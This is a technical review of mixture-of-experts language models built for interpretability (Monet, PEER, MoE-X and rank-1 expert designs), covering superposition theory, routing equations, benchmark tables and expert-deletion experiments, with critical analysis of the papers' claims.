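| Units | Lowest loss with at most one context per unit | Lowest loss with sharing allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.693 | 0.520 |
| 5 | 0.412 | 0.347 |
| 6 | 0.173 | 0.173 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 |

Seven units give eight states, one for each of the eight contexts, so the loss can reach zero. Putting two contexts in the same state would then add 0.173 nats to the loss, so training works against sharing. Using a very large number of experts, as Park and colleagues do, is a bet that a language model can reach this point.

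Unlike the units in the example, an expert is a small network that can produce different outputs for different contexts, so two concepts can share an expert without increasing the loss. Even when a model has enough experts to keep concepts separate, doing so may reduce the loss only slightly, and the router may still send unrelated topics to the same expert.

Most MoE models also run several experts on each token, which creates more states without adding units. If up to two of four units can be active at once, there are eleven possible states (none active, four single units and six pairs). That is enough to tell eight contexts apart with zero loss, but at least three of the contexts must use a pair, and the units in those pairs respond to more than one context.

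Neurons can stay polysemantic even when a network has enough of them to give each feature its own. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes how Lecomte and colleagues (2024) studied this case. The random starting weights can by chance push several features towards the same neuron, and noise or a penalty that encourages sparse activity can then keep them there. Jermyn and colleagues found that toy models became more monosemantic with more neurons per layer, though this took more computation. They also made toy models more monosemantic, with no increase in loss, by changing which solution training settled on. The starting point of training can therefore matter as well as the number of neurons.

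### Superposition in small mixture-of-experts models

Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested the 2022 prediction by adding experts to the toy models of Elhage and colleagues. The input $x$ is a list of artificial features, each of which is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A router selects $k$ experts. Each selected expert compresses the list into $m$ hidden dimensions and then tries to restore it:

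$$\hat{x}^e = \mathrm{ReLU}\big((W^e)^\top W^e x + b^e\big).$$

The output is a weighted average of these attempts, and training reduces the squared error, with more weight on features designated as important.

Column $i$ of the matrix $W^e$ is the direction in which expert $e$ stores feature $i$. Its length is close to 1 if the expert stores the feature fully and 0 if the expert ignores it, so the sum of the squared lengths, $\lVert W^e\rVert_F^2$, is roughly the number of features stored. Their measure of superposition divides this by the number of dimensions and averages over experts, where $p_e$ is how often the router uses expert $e$:

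$$\text{features per dimension} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_e p_e\,\frac{\lVert W^e\rVert_F^2}{m}.$$

A value above 1 means that the model stores more features than it has dimensions. The four models compared each had 100 input features and 20 hidden dimensions in total. One was dense (a single network with no router), and the others divided the dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. Superposition was highest in the dense model and fell as the number of experts rose. But the experts also shrank, from five dimensions each to two and then one, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of having more experts from that of having smaller ones.

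Two features interfere only if the same expert stores both, so a router that divides the features among experts removes most of the possible conflicts. However, the model with experts reconstructed its input less accurately than the dense model at every level of sparsity, though the gap narrowed as experts were added.

Chaudhari and colleagues use "more monosemantic" to mean "less superposition", so their measure could give a perfect score to an expert whose neurons each respond to several features, as long as the feature directions are perpendicular. They also train on squared error, so their experiment lacks the pressure that cross-entropy creates to put several features in one neuron. Their results support the prediction about superposition but do not test the objection that changed the Anthropic team's minds.

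Chaudhari and colleagues also looked for the abrupt transitions that occur in dense toy models, where a small change in a feature's rarity or importance can switch it from ignored to stored, or from its own dimension to a shared one. Elhage and colleagues had called these transitions a cause for hope, since a sharp boundary suggests that superposition can be absent on one side of it. Chaudhari and colleagues trained models with two or three features and one or two hidden dimensions per expert. The dense versions had sharp boundaries, but with more experts the changes became mostly gradual. If large MoE models behave similarly, adding experts should reduce superposition gradually, with no threshold beyond which it disappears.

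### Which expert gets which feature

Researchers usually discuss specialisation in terms of how evenly the router divides tokens among experts. Chaudhari and colleagues propose a definition based on features. They call an expert specialised if it "occupies" certain features, meaning that the router sends it inputs containing only those features, and if it stores them with relatively little superposition. When one expert runs at a time, expert $i$ receives the inputs for which $(w_i - w_j)\cdot x > 0$ for every other expert $j$, where $w_i$ is the router's vector for expert $i$. Multiplying $x$ by a positive number doesn't change the signs, so a feature on its own goes to the same expert whether it is weak or strong. Chaudhari and colleagues warn that the idea of occupying a feature may not apply to models that run several experts at once, as most large ones do.

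The router's starting weights affected how cleanly the experts specialised. In models with 20 features and four experts, an expert that started with a single important feature stored only that feature cleanly. When each expert started with five randomly chosen features, it stored only the most important of them cleanly. When all features were equally important, the experts put every feature in superposition. The reported sparsity for the runs with unequal importance is $S = 0.1$, which by the paper's definition means that each feature was present 90% of the time, far more often than features occur in text.

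In a larger test, they trained 100 models with ten experts each, starting from ordinary random weights. Of the 1,000 experts, 461 stored no feature cleanly, 387 stored one, and 152 stored two or more, although each had ten dimensions. Starting each expert on its own set of features reduced the number with no clean feature to 335. So a router does not by itself sort features cleanly into experts, even with only 100 features and simple artificial data.

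They acknowledge that all of this comes from toy models, which have no attention layers and use features that are simpler and more independent than those of real text. They also mention that the models reconstruct their input rather than predict the next token, which is the limitation that matters most for the cross-entropy argument.

### From 32 experts to 1,024

A test on real data needs a known list of concepts, and image classification provides one. *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024) reports experiments on two pretrained vision models, CLIP and DINO, fine-tuned with an expert layer to sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet dataset. The researchers deleted one expert at a time and recorded how much of the accuracy on each class was lost. If accuracy on class $c$ falls from $y_c$ to $\hat{y}_c$, the relative drop is $d_c = (y_c - \hat{y}_c)/y_c$. An expert's class-level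 polysemanticity is the distance between its list of drops and an ideal list, which has a 1 for the class that suffers most and 0 for all the others:

$$p = \lVert d - \mathbb{1}_{\max}\rVert_2.$$

An expert scores 0 if deleting it wipes out one class without harming the rest, and 1 if deleting it wipes out two classes. The average score fell steadily as the number of experts grew from 32 to 1,024. Because the score measures the effect of deleting an expert, it is causal evidence, unlike a list of the expert's top inputs.

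However, the score depends on both how many classes an expert affects and how much it matters to its main class. Deleting an expert that affects only one class, and lowers its accuracy by just 1%, gives a score of 0.99, almost as bad as the score for an expert whose deletion wipes out two classes. A falling average could therefore mean that experts affect fewer classes, that they matter more to their main class, or both. Bar charts in *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* do show the accuracy drops concentrating on fewer classes. The average also leaves out experts whose deletion changed nothing, so it describes only those that matter on their own.

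The largest layer had slightly more experts than there were classes, which is roughly where the need to share should end, judging by the eight-context example. But ImageNet's classes reflect one choice of how finely to divide concepts, and the researchers call them an imperfect proxy for the concepts a model might use. For language models, which have no such list, they give only examples, such as an expert for compound adjectives. In *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025) later built layers with up to 86,015 experts for language models of up to 3 billion parameters. They trained these layers to imitate the outputs of already trained layers, using a form of squared error, so the work doesn't show what next-token training would do with that many experts.

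### An unknown number of features

These results predict that units in large language models should mix fewer concepts as the number of experts grows and a smaller share of them runs on each token. *The Expert Strikes Back* draws this prediction from the toy-model trend and reports that neurons inside experts are less polysemantic in models with sparser routing. The stronger prediction, that mixing stops once there are enough experts, requires knowing how many features there are.

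Nobody knows how many features a language model learns, and no list of them is complete. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the middle layer of the commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had about 34 million units, of which roughly 12 million were active at least once in a sample of ten million tokens. It had units for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although the model could name them all. Rarer concepts needed larger SAEs. These figures are not directly comparable with Monet's 262,144 experts per layer, because Claude 3 Sonnet is a more capable model and SAEs can split one concept into many units. Still, they make it hard to assume that a few hundred thousand units are enough to give each concept its own.

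A model's width doesn't determine how many features it has either. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that the number of features a layer can store and read back grows exponentially with its dimensions, provided few are active at once. The total also depends on how many features we allow for each input. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) proves that if the features of an efficient dictionary occur in sufficiently varied combinations, any smaller dictionary must use at least twice as many features for some inputs to describe every input perfectly. A model that runs few experts per token may therefore need many more experts in total than one that runs many.

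This makes the case for large expert counts hard to refute. If someone finds a polysemantic expert in Monet, a supporter can reply that the model needed more experts, without saying how many. A better test would be to train a series of language models on the same text, increasing the number of experts while keeping their size fixed. If polysemanticity levelled off while many experts went unused, a shortage of experts could not explain the polysemanticity that remained.

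## How models are built to hold one concept per expert

A language model with hundreds of thousands of experts in each layer has two practical problems. An ordinary router is too slow because it compares every token with one vector per expert, and every expert's weights take up memory whether or not the expert runs. PEER, Monet's predecessor, solved the speed problem, and Monet solves the memory problem by assembling its experts from shared parts. This makes 262,144 experts practical, but the sharing also limits how independent each expert can be.

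### Finding a few experts among a million

*Mixture of A Million Experts* (He, 2024) introduces PEER (parameter efficient expert retrieval) to improve models' efficiency and makes no claim about interpretability. A PEER layer has 1,048,576 experts, each a single neuron with its own input and output directions. We can picture them in a grid of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns. The router turns the token's vector into a query and splits it in half. It compares one half with a key for each row and the other with a key for each column, which takes 2,048 short comparisons instead of a million long ones. An expert's score is its row's score plus its column's score.

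To find the $k$ experts with the highest scores, the router takes the $k$ best rows and the $k$ best columns and considers only the $k^2$ experts where they cross. This cannot miss any of the top $k$, because an expert outside the $k$ best rows scores lower than the expert in the same column of each of those rows, and the same argument works for columns. PEER has eight routing heads, which are separate routers that share one pool of experts. Each head chooses 16 experts, so at most 128 neurons act on a token.

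He put one PEER layer in the middle of a transformer and compared models trained with equal computation. At the larger of two compute budgets, the PEER model reached a perplexity of 16.45 on web text, compared with 18.31 for a dense model and 17.12 for a model with 128 large experts. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better. Nearly all of the million experts were active on at least some validation text.

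The remaining obstacle is memory. Park and colleagues calculate that a million of these experts need 4.3 billion parameters per layer if the model's vectors have 2,048 coordinates. Using them in every layer of a model with 1.3 billion active parameters would add 103 billion parameters.

### 262,144 experts from 1,024 parts

Monet keeps the grid but cuts each expert in two. In what Park and colleagues call horizontal decomposition, a layer has 512 bottom parts, which read the input, and 512 top parts, which write the output. Any bottom part can combine with any top part, which gives 512 × 512 = 262,144 composed experts. The expert in row $i$ and column $j$ computes

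$$E_{ij}(x) = V_j\,\sigma(U_i x + b^1_i) + b^2_j.$$

The matrix $U_i$ and the constants $b^1_i$ belong to bottom part $i$, while $V_j$ and $b^2_j$ belong to top part $j$. The activation function $\sigma$ is a squared ReLU. In the 1.4-billion-parameter version, $U_i$ turns a vector of 2,048 numbers into 16 hidden activations, and $V_j$ turns those 16 back into 2,048 numbers. The matrices of one layer hold about 34 million weights, whereas storing 262,144 separate experts of this size would take 17 billion.

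Monet also drops the step in PEER's routing that narrows the combinations of parts down to the best $k$. Each head in Monet chooses some bottom parts and some top parts, and converts each set of scores into weights that add up to one. It then uses every combination of the chosen parts, weighting each pair by the product of its parts' weights.

Suppose a head selects rows 1 and 3, with scores of 3.0 and 2.0, and columns 2 and 4, with scores of 1.5 and 0.2.

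| Expert | Score | Weight in PEER | Weight in Monet |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,2) | 4.5 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| (3,2) | 3.5 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| (1,4) | 3.2 | 0 | 0.16 |
| (3,4) | 2.2 | 0 | 0.06 |

Park and colleagues also built a version with vertical decomposition, which cuts each expert into a left part and a right part. Each part supplies half of the hidden neurons and writes half of the output's coordinates. If $l_i$ and $r_j$ are the activations of the two halves, then, leaving out constants,

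$$E_{ij}(x) = \begin{pmatrix} V^{11}_i\, l_i + V^{12}_i\, r_j \\ V^{21}_j\, l_i + V^{22}_j\, r_j \end{pmatrix}.$$

The routing works as before, and so does the count of 262,144.

### Losses that encourage specialisation

Next-token prediction gives the router no direct reason to use all the parts, or to commit to a few of them on each token. Park and colleagues therefore add two terms to the training loss:

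$$L = L_{\text{LM}} + \lambda L_{\text{unif}} + \lambda L_{\text{amb}}, \qquad \lambda = 0.001.$$

The uniformity loss $L_{\text{unif}}$ is lowest when all parts receive equal shares of the routing weight across the training text. The ambiguity loss $L_{\text{amb}}$ is computed separately for bottom and top parts, as one minus the largest weight a head gives to any part of that kind, and then averaged over both kinds and all heads. It is zero when every head puts all its weight on one bottom part and one top part.

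Neither loss measures whether the tokens sent to an expert have anything in common. If the router sent both citations and Korean text to the same pair with full confidence, the ambiguity loss would be zero. The uniformity loss could even encourage mixing. It pushes each of the 512 bottom parts towards about 0.2% of the routing weight, so a part reserved for a rarer concept would have to take on other concepts too. Composed experts for rare concepts are still possible, because the loss acts on parts, and a pair can be rare even if both of its parts are common.

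Park and colleagues tested several values of $\lambda$ and chose the one with the best average benchmark score. The ambiguity was 0.611 without the extra losses and 0.497 with the chosen value. The heaviest part on each side thus has an average weight of about 0.5, so the heaviest pair has roughly 0.5 × 0.5, or a quarter, of its head's weight, and most of the weight goes to other pairs. Raising $\lambda$ to 0.005 cut the ambiguity to 0.260, which would give the heaviest pair a little over half of the weight, but it slightly lowered the average benchmark score, from 0.510 to 0.502.

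The uniformity loss could fall less, because it was already 6.43 in the model trained without the extra losses and its lowest possible value is $\ln 512$, or 6.24.

### What the number 262,144 hides

The published equations imply several limits on what the composed experts can do separately, and these limits hold regardless of how training turns out.

Within a head, the active experts always form a rectangle in the grid. If (1,2) and (3,4) are active, the head must have chosen rows 1 and 3 and columns 2 and 4, so (1,4) and (3,2) are active too. The head can't make the two extra experts negligible either. Since each weight is a product,

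$$g_{12}\, g_{34} = g_{14}\, g_{32}.$$

If (1,2) and (3,4) both have weight $w$, the weights of (1,4) and (3,2) multiply to $w^2$, so at least one of them is $w$ or more. PEER has a weaker form of this limit. Its scores are sums, so if (1,2) and (3,4) are both in the top $k$, then (1,4) or (3,2) must score at least as high as the lower of the two. Unless scores tie, a PEER head that selects two opposite corners of a rectangle must therefore select a third corner.

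In horizontal decomposition, the active experts of a head also merge into a single calculation. Leaving out the constants $b^2_j$, the head's output is

$$\sum_i \sum_j g^1_i\, g^2_j\, V_j\,\sigma(U_i x + b^1_i) = \Big(\sum_j g^2_j V_j\Big)\Big(\sum_i g^1_i\,\sigma(U_i x + b^1_i)\Big).$$

The first bracket is one matrix, an average of the chosen top parts. The second is a list of 16 numbers, an average of the chosen bottom parts' activations. However many experts are active, the head does the work of a single expert with 16 hidden neurons. Monet's published code uses this kind of shortcut instead of computing the pairs one by one.

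All 512 experts in a row share the same $U_i$, so they compute the same 16 activations from the same 16 input directions and differ only in their outputs. The experts in a column share $V_j$, so each composed expert has a part in common with 1,022 others. In vertical decomposition, the output term $V^{11}_i\, l_i$ is also identical for every expert in row $i$.

A layer of the 1.4-billion-parameter Monet model has 512 × 16 = 8,192 hidden neurons, four times the width of its input, as is common in ordinary feed-forward layers. Monet computes them all and then multiplies most by zero, because sorting tokens among 262,144 experts would be impractical. This weakens the argument that MoE models need less superposition because they can skip the neurons a token doesn't need. In Monet, the routing weights and the extra losses push experts to specialise.

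Park and colleagues compute the routing once for every four layers and reuse it, so the 24 layers form six groups. When they label an expert "U.S. states", the expert's number refers to a position in one group's grid. That position contains four composed experts, one per layer, each with its own weights. All four are active on the same tokens, but they need not do the same thing.

### Whether a composed expert is a unit

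A supporter of Monet could still argue that the composed experts are good units, because a pair's weight is high only when both of its parts have high weights, so the pair can respond much more selectively than either part. If a bottom part is active on place names and a top part on text about the United States, the pair would be most active on American place names. Having several heads also lets the layer activate (1,2) through one head and (3,4) through another, without activating (1,4) or (3,2), as long as each head chooses a single pair.

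The two experts that respond to "Bay", one for Bayesian statistics and one for the Bay Area, are consistent with this reply. If Park and colleagues number experts in the paper as they do in their code, expert 54,136 is in row 105 and column 376, and expert 48,936 is in row 95 and column 296, counting from zero. They share no parts, so the architecture doesn't prevent them from responding quite differently to the two meanings of "Bay".

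However, selectivity describes when a pair is active, and a monosemantic unit must also have a single role in the computation. In the place-name example, the best description of the layer would probably be a list of its 1,024 parts, since "place name" and "United States" together explain the pair and also explain its neighbours. The pair would then fail the criterion that it cannot be usefully split. It would pass if its parts had no clear meaning on their own, as might be true of the Bayesian expert. Park and colleagues do not label the parts, so the pair could pass or fail.

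A typical token also uses many pairs at once. In an example accompanying their code, Park and colleagues count the composed experts whose weights, summed over the heads, exceed 0.01. For the phrase "City and County of San Francisco", the count ranges from 11 for "of" to 102 for "County". The count for "Francisco" is 67, so a label for one of those experts explains only a small part of what the layer does with the word.

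Deleting a single pair takes extra work because other pairs also use its two parts. One has to expand the routing into a table of 262,144 weights and set one entry to zero. The resulting weights are no longer all products of row and column weights, so the router could not have produced them. Such deletions can still be useful, but they test the layer in a state that never occurred in training.

### The cost in performance

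To test whether this design hurts performance, Park and colleagues trained Monet models and ordinary dense models with the Llama architecture on the same 100 billion tokens, then tested them on eight benchmarks of knowledge and common-sense reasoning. The figures are average scores with no examples in the prompt (zero-shot).

| Approximate size | Llama | Monet, vertical | Monet, horizontal |
|---|---|---|---|
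| 0.8 billion parameters | 0.463 | 0.453 | 0.446 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.484 | 0.478 | 0.463 |
| 4 billion | 0.520 | 0.511 | 0.503 |

The vertical version scores about one percentage point or less below the dense model, and the horizontal version about two. With five examples in the prompt, the vertical version was 1.7 points behind at the largest size. The gap shows no sign of closing as the models grow, although three sizes are too few to establish a trend. Monet also used about 8% more computation than the dense model at 1.4 billion parameters. If it had not shared routing across layers, it would have used 29% more, for almost the same benchmark score.

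This is a small sacrifice if the experts are interpretable. Park and colleagues contrast it with the effect of replacing a model's activations with SAE reconstructions. The average score of Gemma 2 2B fell from 0.571 to 0.473 with SAEs on the outputs of its feed-forward layers, and to 0.337 with SAEs on the main vectors that pass between layers. In the latter case, the model was close to guessing on several benchmarks.

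The comparison supports the case for building units into the model, but it overstates how much using SAEs hurts performance. A researcher can run an SAE alongside a model and leave the original activations in place, which doesn't affect performance, though the explanation is then incomplete. An organisation that already has a strong model can also train SAEs for it, whereas using Monet means training a new model from scratch.

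### Routing to the sparsest experts

In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (ICML 2025), Yang, Venhoff and colleagues instead hope to make the neurons inside the experts interpretable. Their model, MoE-X, has only eight large experts per layer and runs two of them on each token. They reason that an MoE layer is equivalent to one very wide feed-forward layer in which most neurons are off. In preliminary tests on small models, wider layers with fewer active neurons were easier to interpret.

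MoE-X adds two features to an ordinary MoE model. Its experts use ReLU, so many activations are exactly zero, and its router prefers the experts that it expects to have the fewest active neurons. Counting those neurons directly would mean running every expert, so the router estimates the number from the weights. If the weights leading into an expert's $D$ neurons behaved like random draws from a bell curve, the neurons' inputs for a given token would also follow a bell curve, with some mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$. The expected number of active neurons would then be

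$$D\,\Phi(\mu/s),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. The router picks the two experts with the lowest estimates. Despite the crude assumption, its scores tracked the true counts closely, with a correlation stronger than −0.95.

Yang and colleagues tested the design on models trained to predict the text of chess games. Chess has a known list of relevant facts, such as which piece stands on which square. To compute a coverage score, they find the unit that best detects each fact, rate how well it does so on a scale from 0 to 1, and average over the facts. A second score measures how well one can reconstruct the board from all the units together.

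| Model | Loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense (GPT-2 style) | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| PEER | 0.214 | 0.323 | 0.426 |
| Monet, horizontal | 0.210 | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Monet, vertical | 0.212 | 0.283 | 0.482 |
| Ordinary MoE, 8 experts | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

Monet and PEER predicted chess moves about as well as the dense model but scored lower on both measures of interpretability. Yang and colleagues suspect that product keys are the cause, because the keys make the experts' routing scores depend on one another, which keeps the experts from working independently. The rectangle is one form of that dependence. Their explanation remains a hypothesis because they did not train a version of Monet or PEER with independent keys for comparison.

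The result seriously undermines the idea that more experts automatically means cleaner units, but it is less damaging to Monet than it looks. Yang and colleagues scored hidden activations multiplied by routing weights, while Park and colleagues' claim concerns which tokens a composed expert is used for. Such an expert might be selective even if its 16 neurons are not. This doesn't apply to PEER, because each of its experts is a single neuron. The models with eight experts also had an advantage, because coverage uses the best unit for each fact and they had more units to choose from. Yang and colleagues matched the number of active parameters, which gave these models 16,384 neurons in a layer, compared with 4,096 in the dense model.

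Most of MoE-X's improvement in coverage over the dense model came from the MoE architecture, since an ordinary MoE model scored nearly as well. The ReLU experts produced most of the gain in reconstruction, raising the score from 0.734 to 0.829. Adding the new router raised it only to 0.840, and the router without ReLU lowered coverage.

Yang and colleagues also trained language models on ten billion tokens of web text. On one test set, the smaller MoE-X had a perplexity of 19.42, which was worse than an ordinary MoE model (18.36) but better than a dense one (22.83). The larger MoE-X reached 14.78, better than both the ordinary MoE model (15.43) and the dense one (17.19). Part of the lead over the dense models comes from size, because MoE-X used about 50% more active parameters.

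The MoE-X paper measured interpretability by asking a language model to label 1,000 randomly chosen units, based on texts that activated them. The same language model then used the labels to predict which other texts would activate each unit. The smaller MoE-X did about as well on this test as SAE units from a small GPT-2, and the larger MoE-X did better. This is evidence that short descriptions can predict when MoE-X's neurons are active. The test doesn't measure what the neurons do, and the comparison doesn't include Monet.

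### One direction in, one direction out

Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, reduce each expert to a single neuron, as PEER does, but without product keys. Their models have eight layers of 1,024 experts each. The router places tokens and experts in a shared 64-dimensional space and sends each token to the 12 nearest experts in each layer. Each expert is "rank-1", meaning it reads one direction of its input and writes one direction of the output. Ternovtsii and Bilak call such experts "monosemantic by construction".

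Their own inspection does not bear this out. They multiplied each expert's output direction by the matrix that the model uses to score possible next tokens, and read off the ten words it favoured most. One expert's list included "before", "after", "prior" and "earlier", and another's consisted of European capitals. By hand, they sorted all 8,192 experts into four groups:

- About 15% were clear specialists, with ten words from a single category.
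- About 8% seemed to read one concept and write another, such as reading verb stems and writing suffixes.
- About 12% absorbed very common tokens and debris from the way the text had been cut into tokens.
- The remaining 65% were moderately polysemantic.

This method may miss single-concept experts in early layers, because an early expert could write a clean signal that later layers use without favouring any particular set of words. The 65% figure is therefore not a firm measurement of polysemanticity, but it is enough to show that the architecture alone doesn't prove that each expert holds one concept.

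Calling an expert single-concept "by construction" conflates having one direction with having one concept. In the earlier example of three features in two dimensions, citations are at (1, 0), HTTP requests at (−0.5, 0.87) and Korean text at (−0.5, −0.87). A neuron that reads the single direction (0.5, 0.87) has a dot product of 0.5 with citations, 0.5 with HTTP requests and −1 with Korean, so it responds equally to citations and HTTP requests. Similarly, a neuron that writes the single direction halfway between those that favour "London" and "seven" makes both words more likely. Ordinary neurons in a dense model also read one direction and write one direction, and they are the standard example of polysemantic units.

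Unlike an ordinary neuron, a rank-1 expert has a router that sends it only nearby tokens, so it might respond to citations and never receive an HTTP request. The architecture does not guarantee this, because it depends on what the router learns.

Ternovtsii and Bilak also find that the read and write directions of most experts are nearly perpendicular, and conclude that the experts read one concept and write a different one. The measurement is weak evidence for that conclusion, because two directions chosen at random in a space of 1,024 dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. It does show that the experts don't simply copy their input.

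*Interpretable by Construction* also uses rank-1 experts, but makes a more modest claim. The post aims to make interpretability a structural property of the model, and calls its title "the guiding vision, not a property I've demonstrated". Its remaining goals include single-concept units and an explanation of what each expert computes, beyond what it tends to fire on.

### Suppressing and steering single experts

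Ternovtsii and Bilak then tested their labels by intervention. They blocked one expert at a time, on prompts that suited its category, and measured the change in the total probability of words in that category.

| Category of the blocked expert | Change in probability of its words |
|---|---|
| Time | −33.7% |
| Geography | −23.2% |
| Numbers | 0.0% |
| Discourse connectives, such as "moreover" | −0.4% |

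Blocking a random expert had no effect, but this is a weak control. Only 12 of a layer's 1,024 experts act on a given token, so a random expert would usually have been inactive anyway. Blocking a random active expert would have been a fairer comparison. Ternovtsii and Bilak similarly explain that blocking the experts for numbers and connectives had no effect because the router rarely selected them for the test prompts. If so, the model predicted numbers and connectives well without the experts labelled for them.

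In another test, replacing the output direction of a geography expert reduced the probability of geographical words by 45.8% on relevant prompts and did not change it on control prompts. This is the paper's cleanest evidence that one expert can matter for one category, because only the expert's output changed while the routing stayed the same.

They also steered the model by moving a token towards a chosen expert in the routing space. On suitable prompts, this raised the probability of time words by 191%, number words by 63%, geographical words by 41% and connectives by 7%. On a wider set of 44 prompts, including unrelated ones such as the start of a recipe, the median increase for time words was 321%. Across ten categories, the effects ranged from 3% to 453%.

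Steering towards the number expert worked although blocking it did nothing. Blocking tests whether the model relies on an expert, while steering tests what happens when one pushes the model towards it. Steering also affects other experts, because moving a token changes its distance to every expert in the layer and so switches some of them on or off. When Ternovtsii and Bilak steered towards a time expert and a geography expert in the same layer, the effect on time words dropped from 567% to 41%, which they attribute to these changes in routing. Steering towards experts in different layers preserved most of both effects.

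These models all have 76 to 84 million parameters and were trained on about 14 passes through a collection of Wikipedia articles. Ternovtsii and Bilak make no claim about larger models, more varied text or experts with more than one neuron. Steering worked less well for military and legal words, with increases of about 20%, and they suggest that safety-relevant content may be spread over more experts.

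## What deleting experts shows about where knowledge sits

The best evidence that Monet's experts hold separate pieces of knowledge comes from deleting them. Park and colleagues removed tens of thousands of experts at a time, chosen by subject, programming language or association with toxic text, and measured which abilities the model lost. This tests whether the model needs those experts, which can't be learned from a list of top tokens because the list shows only when the router uses an expert. Park and colleagues conclude that the experts capture "mutually exclusive aspects of knowledge". The deletions show that some groups of experts matter much more for one task than for others, but they are weaker evidence about where the knowledge sits and reveal very little about single experts.

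### Fourteen subjects

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. Park and colleagues sorted its 57 subjects into 14 domains and compared how much the router used each expert in each domain. They counted an expert as a biology expert, for example, if its routing probability for biology was at least twice as high as for any other domain. About a third of all experts qualified for some domain. The researchers then deleted one domain's experts in all six groups of layers and retested the model on the whole exam.

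They identify the model only as the 1.4-billion-parameter Monet, but its average score before deletion, 35.2%, matches that of the vertical version (the horizontal version scored 33.8%). Guessing would score 25%, so most of the 35.2% does not reflect knowledge. The last column below shows the drop in accuracy divided by how far the original score was above 25%.

| Domain | Experts deleted | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Share of above-chance score lost |
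|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 39,551 | 40.46 | 35.80 | 30% |
| Business | 24,234 | 47.51 | 42.90 | 20% |
| Chemistry | 30,155 | 29.56 | 24.08 | all |
| Computer science | 28,766 | 28.30 | 27.25 | 32% |
| Economics | 27,001 | 31.26 | 28.94 | 37% |
| Engineering | 24,183 | 33.79 | 29.66 | 47% |
| Health | 62,398 | 38.54 | 35.33 | 24% |
| History | 118,407 | 39.29 | 37.16 | 15% |
| Law | 47,179 | 32.08 | 31.27 | 11% |
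| Maths | 17,787 | 25.33 | 22.23 | none to lose |
| Philosophy | 26,863 | 37.86 | 36.35 | 12% |
| Physics | 22,594 | 31.30 | 30.09 | 19% |
| Psychology | 17,694 | 39.93 | 37.34 | 17% |
| Other | 11,045 | 37.22 | 36.85 | 3% |

The deletions removed about a quarter of the above-chance score, averaged over the domains. So even on this test, most of what the model had learned about biology remained after its biology experts were deleted. Some of the larger percentages are also based on very few questions. The engineering set has only 145, so its drop amounts to six more wrong answers.

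The case for Monet rests on how little deleting one domain's experts affected the other domains. A deletion lowered the score in its own domain by 2.7 points on average and scores in the other domains by 0.2. Removing 118,407 history experts, three times as many as were removed for biology, lowered the biology score by only half a point. The damage therefore depends on which experts are removed, not just how many.

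The separation has exceptions. Deleting the physics experts lowered the chemistry score by 1.7 points and the business score by 1.6, but the physics score by only 1.2. Deleting the chemistry experts lowered the biology score by 2.4 points. Chemistry and biology share a good deal of subject matter, so the drop in biology would make sense if some knowledge serves both, but it doesn't fit well with the description "mutually exclusive". The drop in business may be noise.

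### What the selection rule picks out

The selection rule accounts for part of the selectivity. An expert qualifies for biology only if the router uses it at most half as much for every other domain. Deleting an expert that the router rarely uses for history can't hurt performance on history much, whatever the expert contains. But the rule doesn't guarantee that performance on biology will drop, so a drop there is more informative than the smaller effect on other domains.

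The rule also doesn't require a biology expert to have anything to do with biology as a concept. Park and colleagues print example experts for each domain. Expert 234,514 looks like a good biology expert, responding to plants, trees and bees. Expert 168,250, also listed under biology, responds to text about extinction but also to the letters "tort" in "tortoiseshell", "tortilla" and "tortured". One of the economics experts responds to the start of "Obama", "Insider trading" and "Inspector Morse". A maths expert responds to "centimeters", "half-million" and "graphic designer".

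These experts could all be useful for their domains, and deleting them could lower the scores in those domains. A group of 39,551 experts can be selective for biology even if many of them are polysemantic, as long as their other uses lie outside the 13 other domains or do not affect the answers. Selection by domain therefore can't show that any single expert holds a single concept. "Biology" may also be too broad a category. *The Expert Strikes Back* finds that experts in ordinary MoE models often specialise in narrow tasks rather than broad domains.

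Park and colleagues call their selection criteria "basic and minimal". One improvement would be to choose the experts using one set of biology texts and test the deletion on questions from a different source. Another would be to delete the same number of experts that are just as active on biology questions but don't meet the criteria. If that did as much damage, it would suggest that the experts meeting the criteria were highly active rather than specialised in biology.

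### Four models, four ways of deleting

Park and colleagues compared Monet with three other models and found that deletions in those models did more damage to other domains. The figures below are averages over the 14 deletions, in percentage points.

| Model | What they deleted | Change in target domain | Change in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monet | Experts that met the rule, 2.2% per domain | −2.7 | −0.2 |
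| Llama (dense) | Neurons assigned to the domain, 6% per domain | −2.2 | −1.1 |
| OLMoE (ordinary MoE) | The expert most often ranked first in the domain | −4.9 | −2.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B with SAEs | SAE units assigned to the domain | −4.2 | −4.0 |

The row for Gemma overstates the damage from the deletions because it measures the drop from the original model. Replacing the model's activations with SAE reconstructions had already lowered the score by 3.9 points before anyone deleted a unit. Measured from that lower starting point, the deletions changed the score by −0.3 points in the target domain and −0.1 in the other domains. The SAE deletions therefore did almost nothing, which may mean that the selected units were the wrong ones or that the model could do without them.

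OLMoE had no experts that met the twofold rule, so Park and colleagues used a different rule for it. They see this as a sign that its experts mix subjects, and it probably is. But removing one of OLMoE's large experts is also much cruder than removing thousands of tiny ones. As a share of their above-chance scores, OLMoE and Monet lost about the same amount in the target domain (27% and 26%), but OLMoE lost far more in other domains.

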